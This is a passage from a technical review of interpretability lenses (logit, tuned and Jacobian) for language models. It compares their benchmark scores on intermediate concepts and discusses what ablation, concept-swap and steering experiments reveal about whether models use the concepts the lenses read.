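Even in this small case, the result depends on whether "spiders" counts as "spider". It also depends on the wording, because "has" could continue as "has been", which a model could predict without identifying the spider. A miss on this prompt would therefore mean less than a miss on the question about the number of legs.

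Gurnee and colleagues count a concept as recovered at k if it is among the top k tokens of the reading at any layer. The share of concepts recovered is called pass@k. They compute it for a range of values of k, plot it against the logarithm of k and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If k runs from 1 to K and the best rank of a concept over all layers is r, that concept contributes

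score = 1 − log r / log K

or nothing if r is larger than K. With K = 1,000, for example, rank 1 scores 1, rank 10 scores 0.67 and rank 100 scores 0.33. The average can hide large differences. A lens that ranks half the concepts first and the other half 1,000th scores 0.5, and so does a lens that ranks every concept about 32nd.

### Six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues put together six sets of prompts and chose one position in each prompt to read. The Jacobian lens ranked first on all six sets, the logit lens second and the tuned lens last.

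| Set | Kind of intermediate concept | Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | A fact needed to find another fact, such as "Mars" on the way to "red" | Modest | Last |
| Association | A concept that the text suggests without naming it | Modest | Last, with almost nothing recovered |
| Multilingual | A meaning in one language on the way to a word in another, such as "big" before 大 | Substantial | Last |
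| Order of operations | A partial result, such as 21 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | Substantial | Last |
| Poetry | A planned rhyme, such as "fight" after a line ending in "night" | Substantial | Last, with almost nothing recovered |
| Typo | The word behind a misspelling | Substantial | Last |

The Jacobian lens's lead on multihop prompts is modest partly because pass@k gives full credit for a concept found at any layer, with no extra credit for finding it earlier. In the Mars example, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 (on the paper's scale from 0 to 100) it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

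The examples in the paper are a poor guide to the average results. Gurnee and colleagues chose them to illustrate how the logit lens and the tuned lens go wrong. But in the multilingual example, the logit lens found nearly the same words as the Jacobian lens, although its average on the multilingual set was much lower than the Jacobian lens's.

### Why the tuned lens gives the answer too early

On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, while "Mars" appeared in some layers at lower ranks. This is because training penalises a translator for showing the intermediate concept wherever that concept is not also the next token. For example, if the model's final prediction gives "red" 90 per cent, "Mars" 2 per cent and all other words 8 per cent, a reading with the first two values swapped would correctly rank the intermediate concept first, but it would be 4.8 bits from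 the final prediction.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the tuned lens uses early signals about the kind of token the answer will be to predict the most likely token of that kind. If a state shows only that the answer is a colour, the lens might still rank common colours near the top. So "red" at layer 38 does not show that the model had found the answer by then, and a study that uses the tuned lens to date when a model finds a fact may date it too early.

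The paper's experimental "template lens", built to read longer words, sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate step, as the tuned lens does. Both lenses are fitted to predict the model's output linearly, so the fault probably comes from this fitting rather than from some detail of the tuned lens.

The poor results on association and poetry have the same cause. Gurnee and colleagues took these readings at a full stop and at a line break, where the next token reveals little about the concept. On the poetry example, the tuned lens gave whitespace, which is a reasonable prediction after a line break but contains nothing about the rhyme. The Jacobian lens recovered concepts from the same hidden states, so those states did contain the information. These two sets put the tuned lens at a disadvantage, but it also came last on the other four.

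### How much text the Jacobian lens needs, and what its lead depends on

Ten texts are enough for the Jacobian lens to beat both other lenses. Gurnee and colleagues saw only modest further gains when they increased the number to 1,000. The notes to *jacobian-lens*, the code Anthropic released with the paper, describe about 100 texts as usable.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried other ways of calculating the matrix. One version held the attention patterns fixed, so that a change in the state could alter the information attention moves but not which positions it attends to. Others counted only effects on the same position or only those on later positions, or replaced the mean across texts with the median. They describe the results as fairly consistent, with a small advantage for the mean and the penultimate layer. Leaving out positions followed by punctuation or other non-alphanumeric tokens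 did not meaningfully improve the results.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) responded to the paper at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One contributor, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, interprets the comparison of versions differently. He thinks the versions restricted to a single position only mildly outperform the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage comes from including effects on later positions.

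His example is the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model already looks up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago", although neither is a likely next word. Later positions can retrieve whichever fact is relevant. A lens that includes effects on later positions is more likely to find "basketball" at "Jordan" than a lens aimed at the next word.

The usual explanation for the lens's advantage is that it allows for changes in representation between layers. If Nanda is right, that correction contributes little to the scores on the six sets, and the main gain comes from looking further ahead. But the scores may understate the correction's benefit. Nanda adds that, according to the paper's authors, even the single-position version gives better readings than the logit lens in earlier layers. Intermediate concepts are often still present in late layers, where the logit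 lens works well, so a score that accepts a reading from any layer then shows no difference.

### How demanding the test is

Anthropic wrote the evaluation prompts and released them with the code. Other researchers can inspect them and run them on open models, but they cannot repeat the main measurements because the weights of the Claude models are not public. Because Anthropic chose the prompts, the results also do not establish how often a lens would recover intermediate concepts in ordinary use. All the concepts in the six sets are single tokens, which excludes many names and technical terms.

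Researchers also choose the position at which to read the lens. An example in *jacobian-lens* uses the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" and takes the reading at "boot", the second-to-last token, rather than at "is", where the model gives its answer. Either choice is defensible, but trying many positions and keeping the best would inflate the results. Suppose a lens ranked a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at random, independently at each layer and position. A given word would be in the top 100 at any one layer 0.1 per cent of the time, and at one or more of 25 layers 2.5 per cent of the time. Choosing among ten positions as well would raise this to 22 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues fixed one position per prompt, so luck should explain little of their results.

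Word association is a more serious source of false hits than chance. A text about webs may raise the score of "spider" because the words are associated, even if the model does not use the concept to find the number of legs. The model could also have memorised the answer to the whole question. Accepting a hit at any layer makes such cases harder to spot, since the concept might appear only in layers after the one where the answer appears.

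A stricter test also checks the order of the steps. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires 21, then 42, then 49. In the Jacobian lens's readings, all three numbers were absent for roughly the first third of the layers and then rose together. From about layer 71 they separated in the right order, with 21 ranking first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. Association alone would not easily produce this sequence. Nanda finds it compelling but points out that the plot omits many layers, so the steps may be less sharply separated than they look.

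### Nanda's tests on Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated the tests on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. They fitted the Jacobian lens on 25 texts and wrote new prompts for each set to suit the model's abilities. For comparison, they also looked up the answer and the Chinese word for the intermediate concept, as well as the English word's rank under the logit lens.

Their score was the harmonic mean of the ranks, which is not comparable with the area under the pass@k curve because a few excellent ranks can produce a good harmonic mean even if the others are poor. Suppose one lens ranks four concepts 1st, 100th, 100th and 100th, and another ranks all four 4th. Their harmonic means are nearly equal, at 3.9 and 4, but with K = 1,000 the pass@k areas would be 0.50 and 0.80.

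| Set | Result on Qwen3.6-27B, according to Nanda |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated |
| Typo | Replicated |
| Association | Low scores, but counted as a success |
| Multihop | Weak, with an unclear interpretation |
| Order of operations | Failed |
| Poetry | Failed |

Nanda counts association as a success because the prompts allowed only one correct word and relevant words ranked much higher than others in the examples he inspected. He made this judgement after seeing the scores, though it may well be right. On the multihop prompts, intervening on the answer worked better than intervening on the intermediate concept, and he suspects that the questions were too easy. He suggests that mistakes in the experiment or the weaker model may explain the two failures.

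Two clear successes out of six show that the lens can recover intermediate concepts outside Claude, but not that it does so on all the kinds of prompts in the original paper. The failures are hard to interpret because the team wrote its own prompts and says it did not spend much time improving them.

### The unspoken country in four open models

Ni and Zou's experiment with the unnamed country of the Sagrada Familia avoids several of these weaknesses. Most of their questions came from TwoHopFact, a collection of 45,595 two-step statements. They used a fact only if the model completed the first step, the second step and the whole statement correctly. Between 3 and 9 per cent of the facts met this condition, depending on the model. They used one group of facts to choose the layers and the types of question, registered these choices, and then tested the lenses on facts with different intermediate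 concepts.

Each score is again the top-100 rate minus that of an unrelated control concept, averaged over the chosen layers so that a chance result at one layer has little effect. Even with this control, a country could score well only because the model associates it with the landmark, without using it to reach the answer.

The main test used cases in which the model had gone along with the scripted speakers. The table sets the Jacobian lens's scores from the previous section beside those of the logit lens, and adds which lens ranked the right concept further ahead of the control when Ni and Zou dropped the top-100 limit:

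| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Better lens without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | Jacobian lens |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | No difference |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 | Logit lens, slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.00 | Jacobian lens |

The Jacobian lens scores higher in every model when the limit is the top 100, but its lead depends partly on that limit. In Gemma, the logit lens often ranked the right concept well above the control without getting it into the top 100. Raising the limit to the top 500 reduced the Jacobian lens's lead in Gemma from 0.19 to 0.07. With the limit at the top 10, even the Jacobian lens scored 0.00 in both Gemma and Qwen3.6-27B.

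For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou had also chosen layers where the Jacobian lens did better on the first group of facts. The test on new facts therefore shows that the Jacobian lens still does better at those layers, but not that it does better at every layer. At layer 62 of Qwen3.6-27B, near the output, they found no clear difference between the lenses.

The comparison is fairest in Gemma, because its layers were chosen without regard to the logit lens. When Gemma answered alone, which is the situation closest to an ordinary two-step question, the Jacobian lens scored 0.82 and the logit lens 0.78. The lenses are therefore not as clearly ranked in every model as they are in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the concepts already show up in the logit lens, the extra computation for the Jacobian lens may add little.

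The scores also overstate how often either lens would succeed on two-step questions in general. Ni and Zou kept only types of question for which the lens could recover the concept when the model answered alone. They planned a test in which the intermediate concept was a person, but did not run it because it failed their criteria on the first group of facts.

### What a hit and a miss mean

A hit shows that the hidden state contains information about the concept in a form that the lens can turn into the right word, but not that the task required the concept. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. During the copying, the Jacobian lens's reading moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", although copying the sentence required none of these concepts. Such hits were almost absent without any mention of the calculation. But in this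 task and a similar one about categories, mentioning the target without telling Claude to think about it was enough to produce a hit on most trials.

A hit can also come from overlap between words. Nanda gives the example "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might combine a general representation of "something French" with "capital city" and arrive at "Paris" without computing "France" as a separate step. A lens could still show "France", because the two words have partly overlapping directions in the hidden state. Nanda considers this unlikely for Claude, given the intervention results for that model, but some of his Qwen prompts did seem to fit this pattern.

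Misses are harder to interpret. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, a passage led up to a word that had to be an adjective. When they asked Claude for the next word, it correctly answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the Jacobian lens's readings of the passage. When they asked for the part of speech instead, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model had used the grammatical property in both cases.

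Ni and Zou ran a control in which a coordinator told the models what to answer. The scores for the right intermediate concept fell to between 0.00 and 0.25, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when the models answered alone. A model that has been told the answer does not need to work out the country, but the score alone is not enough to tell whether the concept was absent or the lens missed it. Llama's score of 0.03 in the main test is equally ambiguous, because when Ni and Zou hid its earlier answer from the conversation, the same lens gave 0.25 in the cases where Llama went along with the others.

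## Interventions: does the model use what the lens reads?

A correct intermediate word in a lens reading does not show that the model needs that word to reach its answer. Suppose a hidden state has an entry a, which the lens displays as "spider", and an entry b, which the lens does not display. Both are 3 when the text is about a spider and 0 otherwise. A later layer computes the number of legs from b alone, giving "8" a logit of 2b. The lens then ranks "spider" highly on exactly the texts where the model answers "8". Setting a to 0 leaves the logit of "8" at 6, but setting b to 0 lowers it to 0. Because a and b are always equal, lens readings alone cannot show which of them the later layer uses, however many texts are examined.

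Interventions can test whether the model uses what the lens reads. Ablation removes a direction and measures how much the output changes. Swapping one concept for another is a more demanding test because it predicts a particular new answer. For example, if the model is working out how many legs an animal has and "ant" replaces "spider", it should say "6". Steering adds a vector to the state to produce some behaviour. It gives the weakest evidence about what the model ordinarily uses, because an added vector can change the output even if the model never produces that vector itself.

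### Early tests on the tuned lens

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues tested directions in the hidden state rather than particular words. They looked for the directions that most affect the tuned lens and then checked whether the same directions affect the model. Their method, causal basis extraction, erases a direction v by replacing the state's component along v with its average over many texts. If v is the first entry of the state and that entry averages 0.5, erasing v turns (3, 1) into (0.5, 1). The influence of v on a function f, which can be the lens or the rest of the model, is

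influence of v on f = average of KL( f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased) )

Belrose and colleagues used 131,072 tokens to search for the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased each direction in the model itself, at all positions at once, and measured the effect on the output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction influenced the lens strongly but the model only weakly, so there was no sign that the lens relied on something irrelevant to the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

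A worse lens would probably show some of this correlation too. If the states hardly vary along a direction, erasing it changes little in either the lens or the model, so directions with high variance will tend to rank high for both. Ranking the directions by variance alone would show how much the tuned lens adds. Layer 18 is also three quarters of the way through this model, where the lens has relatively little computation left to approximate.

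A direction can also matter to the lens and the model in opposite ways. Erasing it might raise "dog" in the reading and lower it in the output. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran another test, which they call stimulus-response alignment. They took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the state's content along them with content from a randomly chosen other text, one token position at a time. For each word w, let s(w) be the change in its log-probability in the lens reading and r(w) the change in the model's output. Then

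alignment = Σ p(w) s(w) r(w) / √( Σ p(w) s(w)² · Σ p(w) r(w)² )

where p(w) is the word's probability in the model's original output, and s and r are measured from their averages, weighted by p. The result is an ordinary correlation in which likely words count for more. It is 1 if the lens and the model shift all words in the same proportions, even if the shifts in the model are ten times smaller.

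On Pythia 160M, alignment was higher in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Each lens was tested on its own set of directions, so the tuned lens may have scored higher because it found directions with more predictable effects, because it predicts the effects of a given direction better, or both.

Both tests measure effects on the final prediction, so a lens that shows only the final answer, "red", could pass them whether or not the model computed "Mars" as an intermediate step. Testing whether the model uses an intermediate concept requires intervening on the direction for that concept.

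### Erasing a concept in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested this on the six prompt sets with known intermediate concepts. They removed the state's component along a lens's vector for the concept, such as "Mars", and measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. On the multihop prompts, erasing the Jacobian lens's vector changed the output about twice as much as erasing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's. Calculating the Jacobians with fixed attention patterns could increase the effect further.

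The paper is unclear about where the vectors were erased. The text says at the position of the reading, but the plot's caption says at all positions, with an exception for poetry. The difference matters because the Jacobian lens is built to include effects on later positions.

Part of the Jacobian lens's advantage also follows from how its vectors are computed. They come from average effects on later states, so removing a component along one of them should affect the output more than removing an equally large component along an arbitrary direction. A large KL divergence does not show that the output changed in the right way, since damage to the model also produces one. The comparison would be more convincing if it included the same lens's vectors for unrelated words.

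### How a swap works

A swap avoids most of these problems. It first expresses part of the hidden state as a mixture of two lens vectors, one for the concept the model has worked out and one for its replacement. If V is the matrix with these two vectors as columns, the amounts in the mixture are

c = V⁺h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the best-fitting amounts. The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else in the state as it was:

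new state = h + V( c_swapped − c )

In a toy example, the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the state is (3.3, 0.4, 2). The state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant", because 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.3, 0.4, 0). The 2 in the third entry comes from neither vector, so exchanging the two amounts doesn't change it. The new state has 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", which gives (2.3, 2.4, 2).

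The program has to solve for the amounts of "spider" and "ant" because their vectors overlap. The dot product of the original state and the "ant" vector is 2.3, although the state contains only 0.5 units of "ant". Most of the 2.3 comes from the overlap with "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues applied swaps at all token positions in a range of layers. On the question about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6". A swap also affected a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model had written "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" changed "coming fight" to "morning light", so the swap also altered the word before the rhyme.

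The next test used 50 two-step questions, with each replacement concept chosen at random from the same category as the original. A swap counted as successful only if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's top choice. This happened in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In all three models, swaps with Jacobian lens vectors changed the answer as intended substantially more often than swaps with logit lens or tuned lens vectors. This is better evidence than the ablation result, because the construction of the Jacobian lens does not use facts such as the number of legs an ant has.

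But the vector for "spider" might already contain some "8", and the vector for "ant" some "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. The swap of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier. If it had worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

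Another experiment applied the same swap to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. But only 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded across four categories and sixteen kinds of question. When Gurnee and colleagues doubled the size of the change, 101 succeeded. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens vector. For these concepts, the model may use a representation that the lens does not capture.

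### How much of the concept the lens captures

The toy model at the start of this section had a readable entry and an unreadable copy of it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude. To build a vector for a concept such as "China" without a lens, they averaged the hidden states over prompts that imply China in different ways and subtracted the average for all the concepts in the test. They then split this vector into a combination of 25 Jacobian lens vectors, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder.

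| What they swapped | Answer changed as intended (90 two-step prompts) |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector made of lens vectors | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The readable part is small but has most of the effect on the answer. The last row suggests that even the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept in readable form. So the situation in the toy model seems to be the exception for two-step questions in Claude. This may not apply to other models, since Nanda's team had more success intervening on the answer than on the intermediate concept in Qwen3.6-27B.

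Whether the model uses a word that the lens can read also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. They then swapped the language in the model's activations, for example Spanish for French, at the tokens of the question that followed. When the question asked for the passage's language, the answer changed to "French". When it asked for a famous author in that language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often in all the tasks.

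The readings alone could not have shown this difference. However, the swap affected only the question, so the experiment shows only that writing Spanish does not depend on the word "Spanish" at the question's tokens. The model could still have taken the language from the passage, and the word could matter there.

The reverse case used eleven passages with fixed-width lines, which a model can continue correctly only by tracking the number of characters. When Sonnet 4.5 continued such a passage, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readings, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from "46" to "65". The model used the count in both tasks, but only the second task put it in a form the lens could display.

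To test how much the readable words matter together, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active Jacobian lens vectors at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid deleting the answer itself. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while most predictions on ordinary text changed far less. The ablation had almost no effect on classifying sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions, but it lowered performance on translation and summarising below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. It harmed performance on school mathematics less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. This fits the idea that the readable words hold intermediate results, because written steps can hold those results instead.

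### Counts that never reach the answer

Models often miscount letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that models represent the correct count but fail to use it. They gave twelve models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models' accuracy was not much above the one third expected by chance. Yet linear probes trained on the state at the end of the word recovered the count at most layers with more than 80 per cent accuracy on words not seen in training.

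Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the correct answer gets lost. At each layer they computed

gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

for prompts that the model got wrong. The gap grew sharply in the last layer, by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. They conclude that the last layers actively suppress the correct count.

This measure would rise even without suppression. At a middle layer, the lens may give each of the two tokens a probability of 1 in 50,000, so the gap is close to zero whatever the state contains. At the output, the gap cannot be negative, because the sample includes only prompts where another token ended up more probable than the correct one. If that token ends at 60 per cent and the correct token at 20 per cent, the gap has risen by 40 points, even though the correct token's probability also rose. The difference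 between the two logits at each layer would be more informative.

Activation patching gives some independent support. When Datta and colleagues copied in the output of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B from a run with the correct count, the correct answer became less likely. However, part of the failure could have a simpler explanation, because some of the information may never reach the end of the prompt, where the model has to give its answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes did worse at the end of the prompt than at the end of the word.

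### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, offers what looks like the clearest counter-case to the idea that a lens shows what drives the output. The study uses function vectors, which are meant to carry a task, such as "give the opposite", rather than a particular answer:

function vector = average state with worked examples − average state without them

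steered state = h + α × function vector

Both averages are over 15 inputs at the last token position, and α sets the strength. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, plurals and first letters, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, for a total of 72 pairs of task and model. Nadaf counted steering as successful if average accuracy exceeded 0.10, and the logit lens as successful if, at its best layer, the correct token was among the top ten in more than a tenth of the examples.

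| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected the lens to find answers where steering failed, but this happened in only three cases, all on Mistral. In ten cases, steering worked where the lens failed. The most striking was naming capitals with the base version of Llama, where adding the function vector at layer 4 gave an accuracy of 0.880, while the lens's score never rose above 0.056. Nadaf concludes that function vectors are instructions that the later layers carry out. In support of this, even vectors that steered with more than 90 per cent accuracy gave fragments such as "deo" and "oman" when read directly through the output head. Someone who used the lens to check such a vector would wrongly conclude that it did not work.

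However, the comparison has a basic weakness: the lens readings in the table come from runs without steering. If a function vector makes the model work out an answer it would not otherwise have worked out, there is no reason to expect that answer to be readable in an unsteered run. The comparison is compatible with the idea that the vector acts as an instruction, but it does not show that the model carried an answer in a form the lens could not read.

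The scores also measure different things. Steering gets credit if the answer appears anywhere in a short output, usually of up to five tokens, whereas the lens gets credit only for the next token. The lens's best score for capitals, 0.056, came from layer 32, Llama's last. At that layer the logit lens is the model's own next-token prediction, so when the lens missed the answer, the model was about to produce a different token.

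Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs, and the results differed between model families. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the lens's score for the colours of objects from 0.012 to 0.918. On Llama and Gemma, it hardly changed the score for the tasks where the lens had failed. For capitals on the base version of Llama, the highest score at any layer was 0.078. Nadaf suggests that in Mistral the steering vector rewrites the state to contain the answer, while in Llama and Gemma it changes how attention or the perceptrons work without leaving a readable trace.

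The Llama result needs another explanation at the last layer. If steering makes the model give the correct answer as its next token, that token must rank first in the last layer's reading. A score of 0.078 therefore means that the answer usually came later in the output, the scoring looked for a different token from the one the model wrote, or the readings left out the last layer. Until it is clear which applies, the difference between Mistral and the other families may come from their tokenizers or from how directly they answer.

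### Stronger decoders and the thresholds

Nadaf also checked whether better decoders would find the missing answers. The first check used a restricted tuned lens whose translator multiplies each entry of the state by its own factor and adds a constant. It recovered only one of 14 missing answers, the first-letter task on the instruction-tuned Llama, where the score rose from 0.047 to 0.128. (The number is 14 here and 10 in the main table, and the two counts disagree even for individual models.)

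A diagonal translator cannot mix entries, so it could not undo the rotation in the earlier toy model. Nadaf also trained the translators to reproduce the final hidden state, not the final prediction. The check is therefore weak evidence about whether a full tuned lens would have found the answers. The small improvement on Gemma also doesn't establish that its states are already close to the output head's format, as Nadaf infers, because Gemma may need a change that a diagonal translator cannot make.

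The other check used a small non-linear network as a probe. It had to generalise to inputs absent from its training data and to beat an identical network trained on shuffled labels by at least 0.05. This probe recovered five of the ten missing answers. In the clearest case, first letters on the instruction-tuned Gemma, the score rose from 0.081 with the logit lens to 0.912 with the probe. The shuffled-label control scored 0.346. The state contained the information in a form that the output head could not use.

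Most of the other five cases, which Nadaf describes as invisible to every decoder, are better described as inconclusive. Three concern the colours of objects. A list of ten covers nearly all the common colours, and the control scored between 0.88 and 0.99, which left almost no room to beat it. A fourth concerns synonyms, where the right answers for new words had probably seldom been labels in training, so the probe had little chance to learn to name them. The remaining case is first letters on the base version of Llama.

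The threshold and the choice of steering strength also affect the counts. The score of 0.081 for Gemma's first letters would have counted as a success with a threshold of 0.08. Nadaf tried at least eight values of the steering strength α at different layers and reported the best accuracy, which favours steering, especially if the same examples were used to choose the setting and to score it. Two of the three reverse cases come from the sentiment-reversal task, where the lens had a different scoring rule. The study is good evidence that a function vector can steer a model without being readable itself, but much weaker evidence that the answers it produces bypass anything a lens could read.

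### When other layers compensate

Ablation also has a weakness, because the rest of the model responds to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Hydra Effect* by comparing ablation with direct logit attribution, which measures a component's direct contribution to the output. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

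McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than its attribution suggested, even though later layers lose its output too. They then recomputed every layer's attribution after ablating one attention layer. In their examples, where the ablated layer had a high attribution, a later attention layer contributed much more than before, and several later perceptrons that had been lowering the top answer's score lowered it less.

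With invented numbers, the effect looks like this:

| Contribution to the logit of "baseball" | Intact model | After ablating layer A |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer A | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Later attention layer | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Later perceptrons | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Attribution gives layer A a contribution of 3.0 to the logit, but ablating A lowers the logit by only 1.2. Both numbers are correct. The first measures what A writes in the intact model, and the second measures the drop that remains after the other layers adjust to A's removal. Using the attribution score to predict the effect of ablation would therefore overestimate it by a factor of 2.5.

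Some of this compensation can happen without any layer responding to the removal. Removing a component usually shortens the final state, so the normalisation enlarges the remaining logits. This effect should be smaller in McGrath and colleagues' experiment, because they replaced a layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts instead of setting it to zero. They found only partial compensation, and they describe their first examples as largely anecdotal.

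Compensation also affects tests of lens readings. If erasing the direction for "Mars" barely changes the answer, the model may not have used that direction, or a later layer may have supplied the same information again. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the direction. Swapping the concept for another at every position and across many layers is less vulnerable to this problem, because later swaps replace the concept again if a layer restores it.

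### When later layers erase what earlier ones wrote

Later layers can also remove the output of earlier layers in the intact model. Researchers had suspected that some components clear out information that is no longer needed, because the residual stream has limited room. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found examples in a small four-layer transformer, where certain attention heads consistently removed the output of earlier heads.

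Erasure makes attribution misleading. If an early head adds 4 to the logit of "jazz" and a later head removes it by adding −4, attribution shows one head strongly promoting "jazz" and another strongly suppressing it. But the later head is only removing what the early head added, so the early head's direct contribution never reaches the output. The contributions still sum to the right total, but each is misleading on its own. A logit lens reading taken between the two heads would be just as misleading, because it would include the contribution to "jazz" that the later head removes.

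Such reversals appear to be common in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between the updates of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the updates of neighbouring layers pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. If both updates are equally long, −0.2 means the second layer cancels a fifth of the first layer's update. The updates of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions.

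Unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries would almost never have a cosine as low as −0.1, so −0.2 is a large departure from what unrelated vectors would give. Two layers might also happen to push in opposite directions regardless of the input. To allow for this, Patrawala and colleagues paired updates drawn independently from each layer's actual outputs. Typical values were still about three standard deviations from what this pairing predicts. In the OLMo models, the pattern was absent early in training and strengthened as training went on. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

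They interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing those that do not fit. The reversals were strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, where researchers often look for intermediate concepts. The next layer may therefore partly remove a word that appears in a single layer's reading, so a word that stays for several layers is better evidence.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so the idea that layers steadily build up a prediction may fit GPT-2 better than Llama or Gemma. The Jacobian lens should account for some of the reversals, because its matrix includes the average response of later layers. If the next layer always removed 60 per cent of what the current layer wrote about "jazz", the logit lens would show the full amount and the Jacobian lens only the remaining 40 per cent. But if the next layer removes "jazz" entirely in some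 texts and keeps it in others, the averaged matrix gives the same 40 per cent in both, and only an intervention on the particular text can distinguish the two cases.

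## Tasks that the lenses suit and tasks that they miss

Researchers can only use interventions to test concepts they can find. A lens may be unable to show a concept because the vocabulary has no token for it, or because training never required the output head to read the kind of state that holds it. In some architectures, the part of the model under study has no output head.

### What a list of tokens leaves out

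Suppose a model reads a chain of emails and infers that Ben is blackmailing Anna for 4,917 dollars. Its tokenizer splits "blackmail" into "black" and "mail" and gives every digit its own token. Even an excellent lens reading might be "black", "Anna", "9", "Ben", "dollars", "4", "7", "1". "Black" could be a colour, the digits could equally mean 9,471, and the list doesn't show who is blackmailing whom.

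Lens readings can split a concept into separate tokens and leave out how the tokens relate. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens gave the fragments "black" and "ext" on a transcript about blackmail. The concept of a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in text that a model reads) appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. The paper adds that a reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates the three.

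The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens don't remove this restriction, because they use the same output head.

### Fragments, synonyms and whole words

The simplest workaround for a word that spans several tokens is to score only its first token. This fails when several candidates begin with the same token, as "blackmail" and "blackboard" might. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, avoided this problem by dropping every word that shared its first token with its English translation. They started from 139 Chinese words with one-token English translations, and only 56 of the French equivalents remained. The words left after such filtering are those that look least like English, so they may not be typical.

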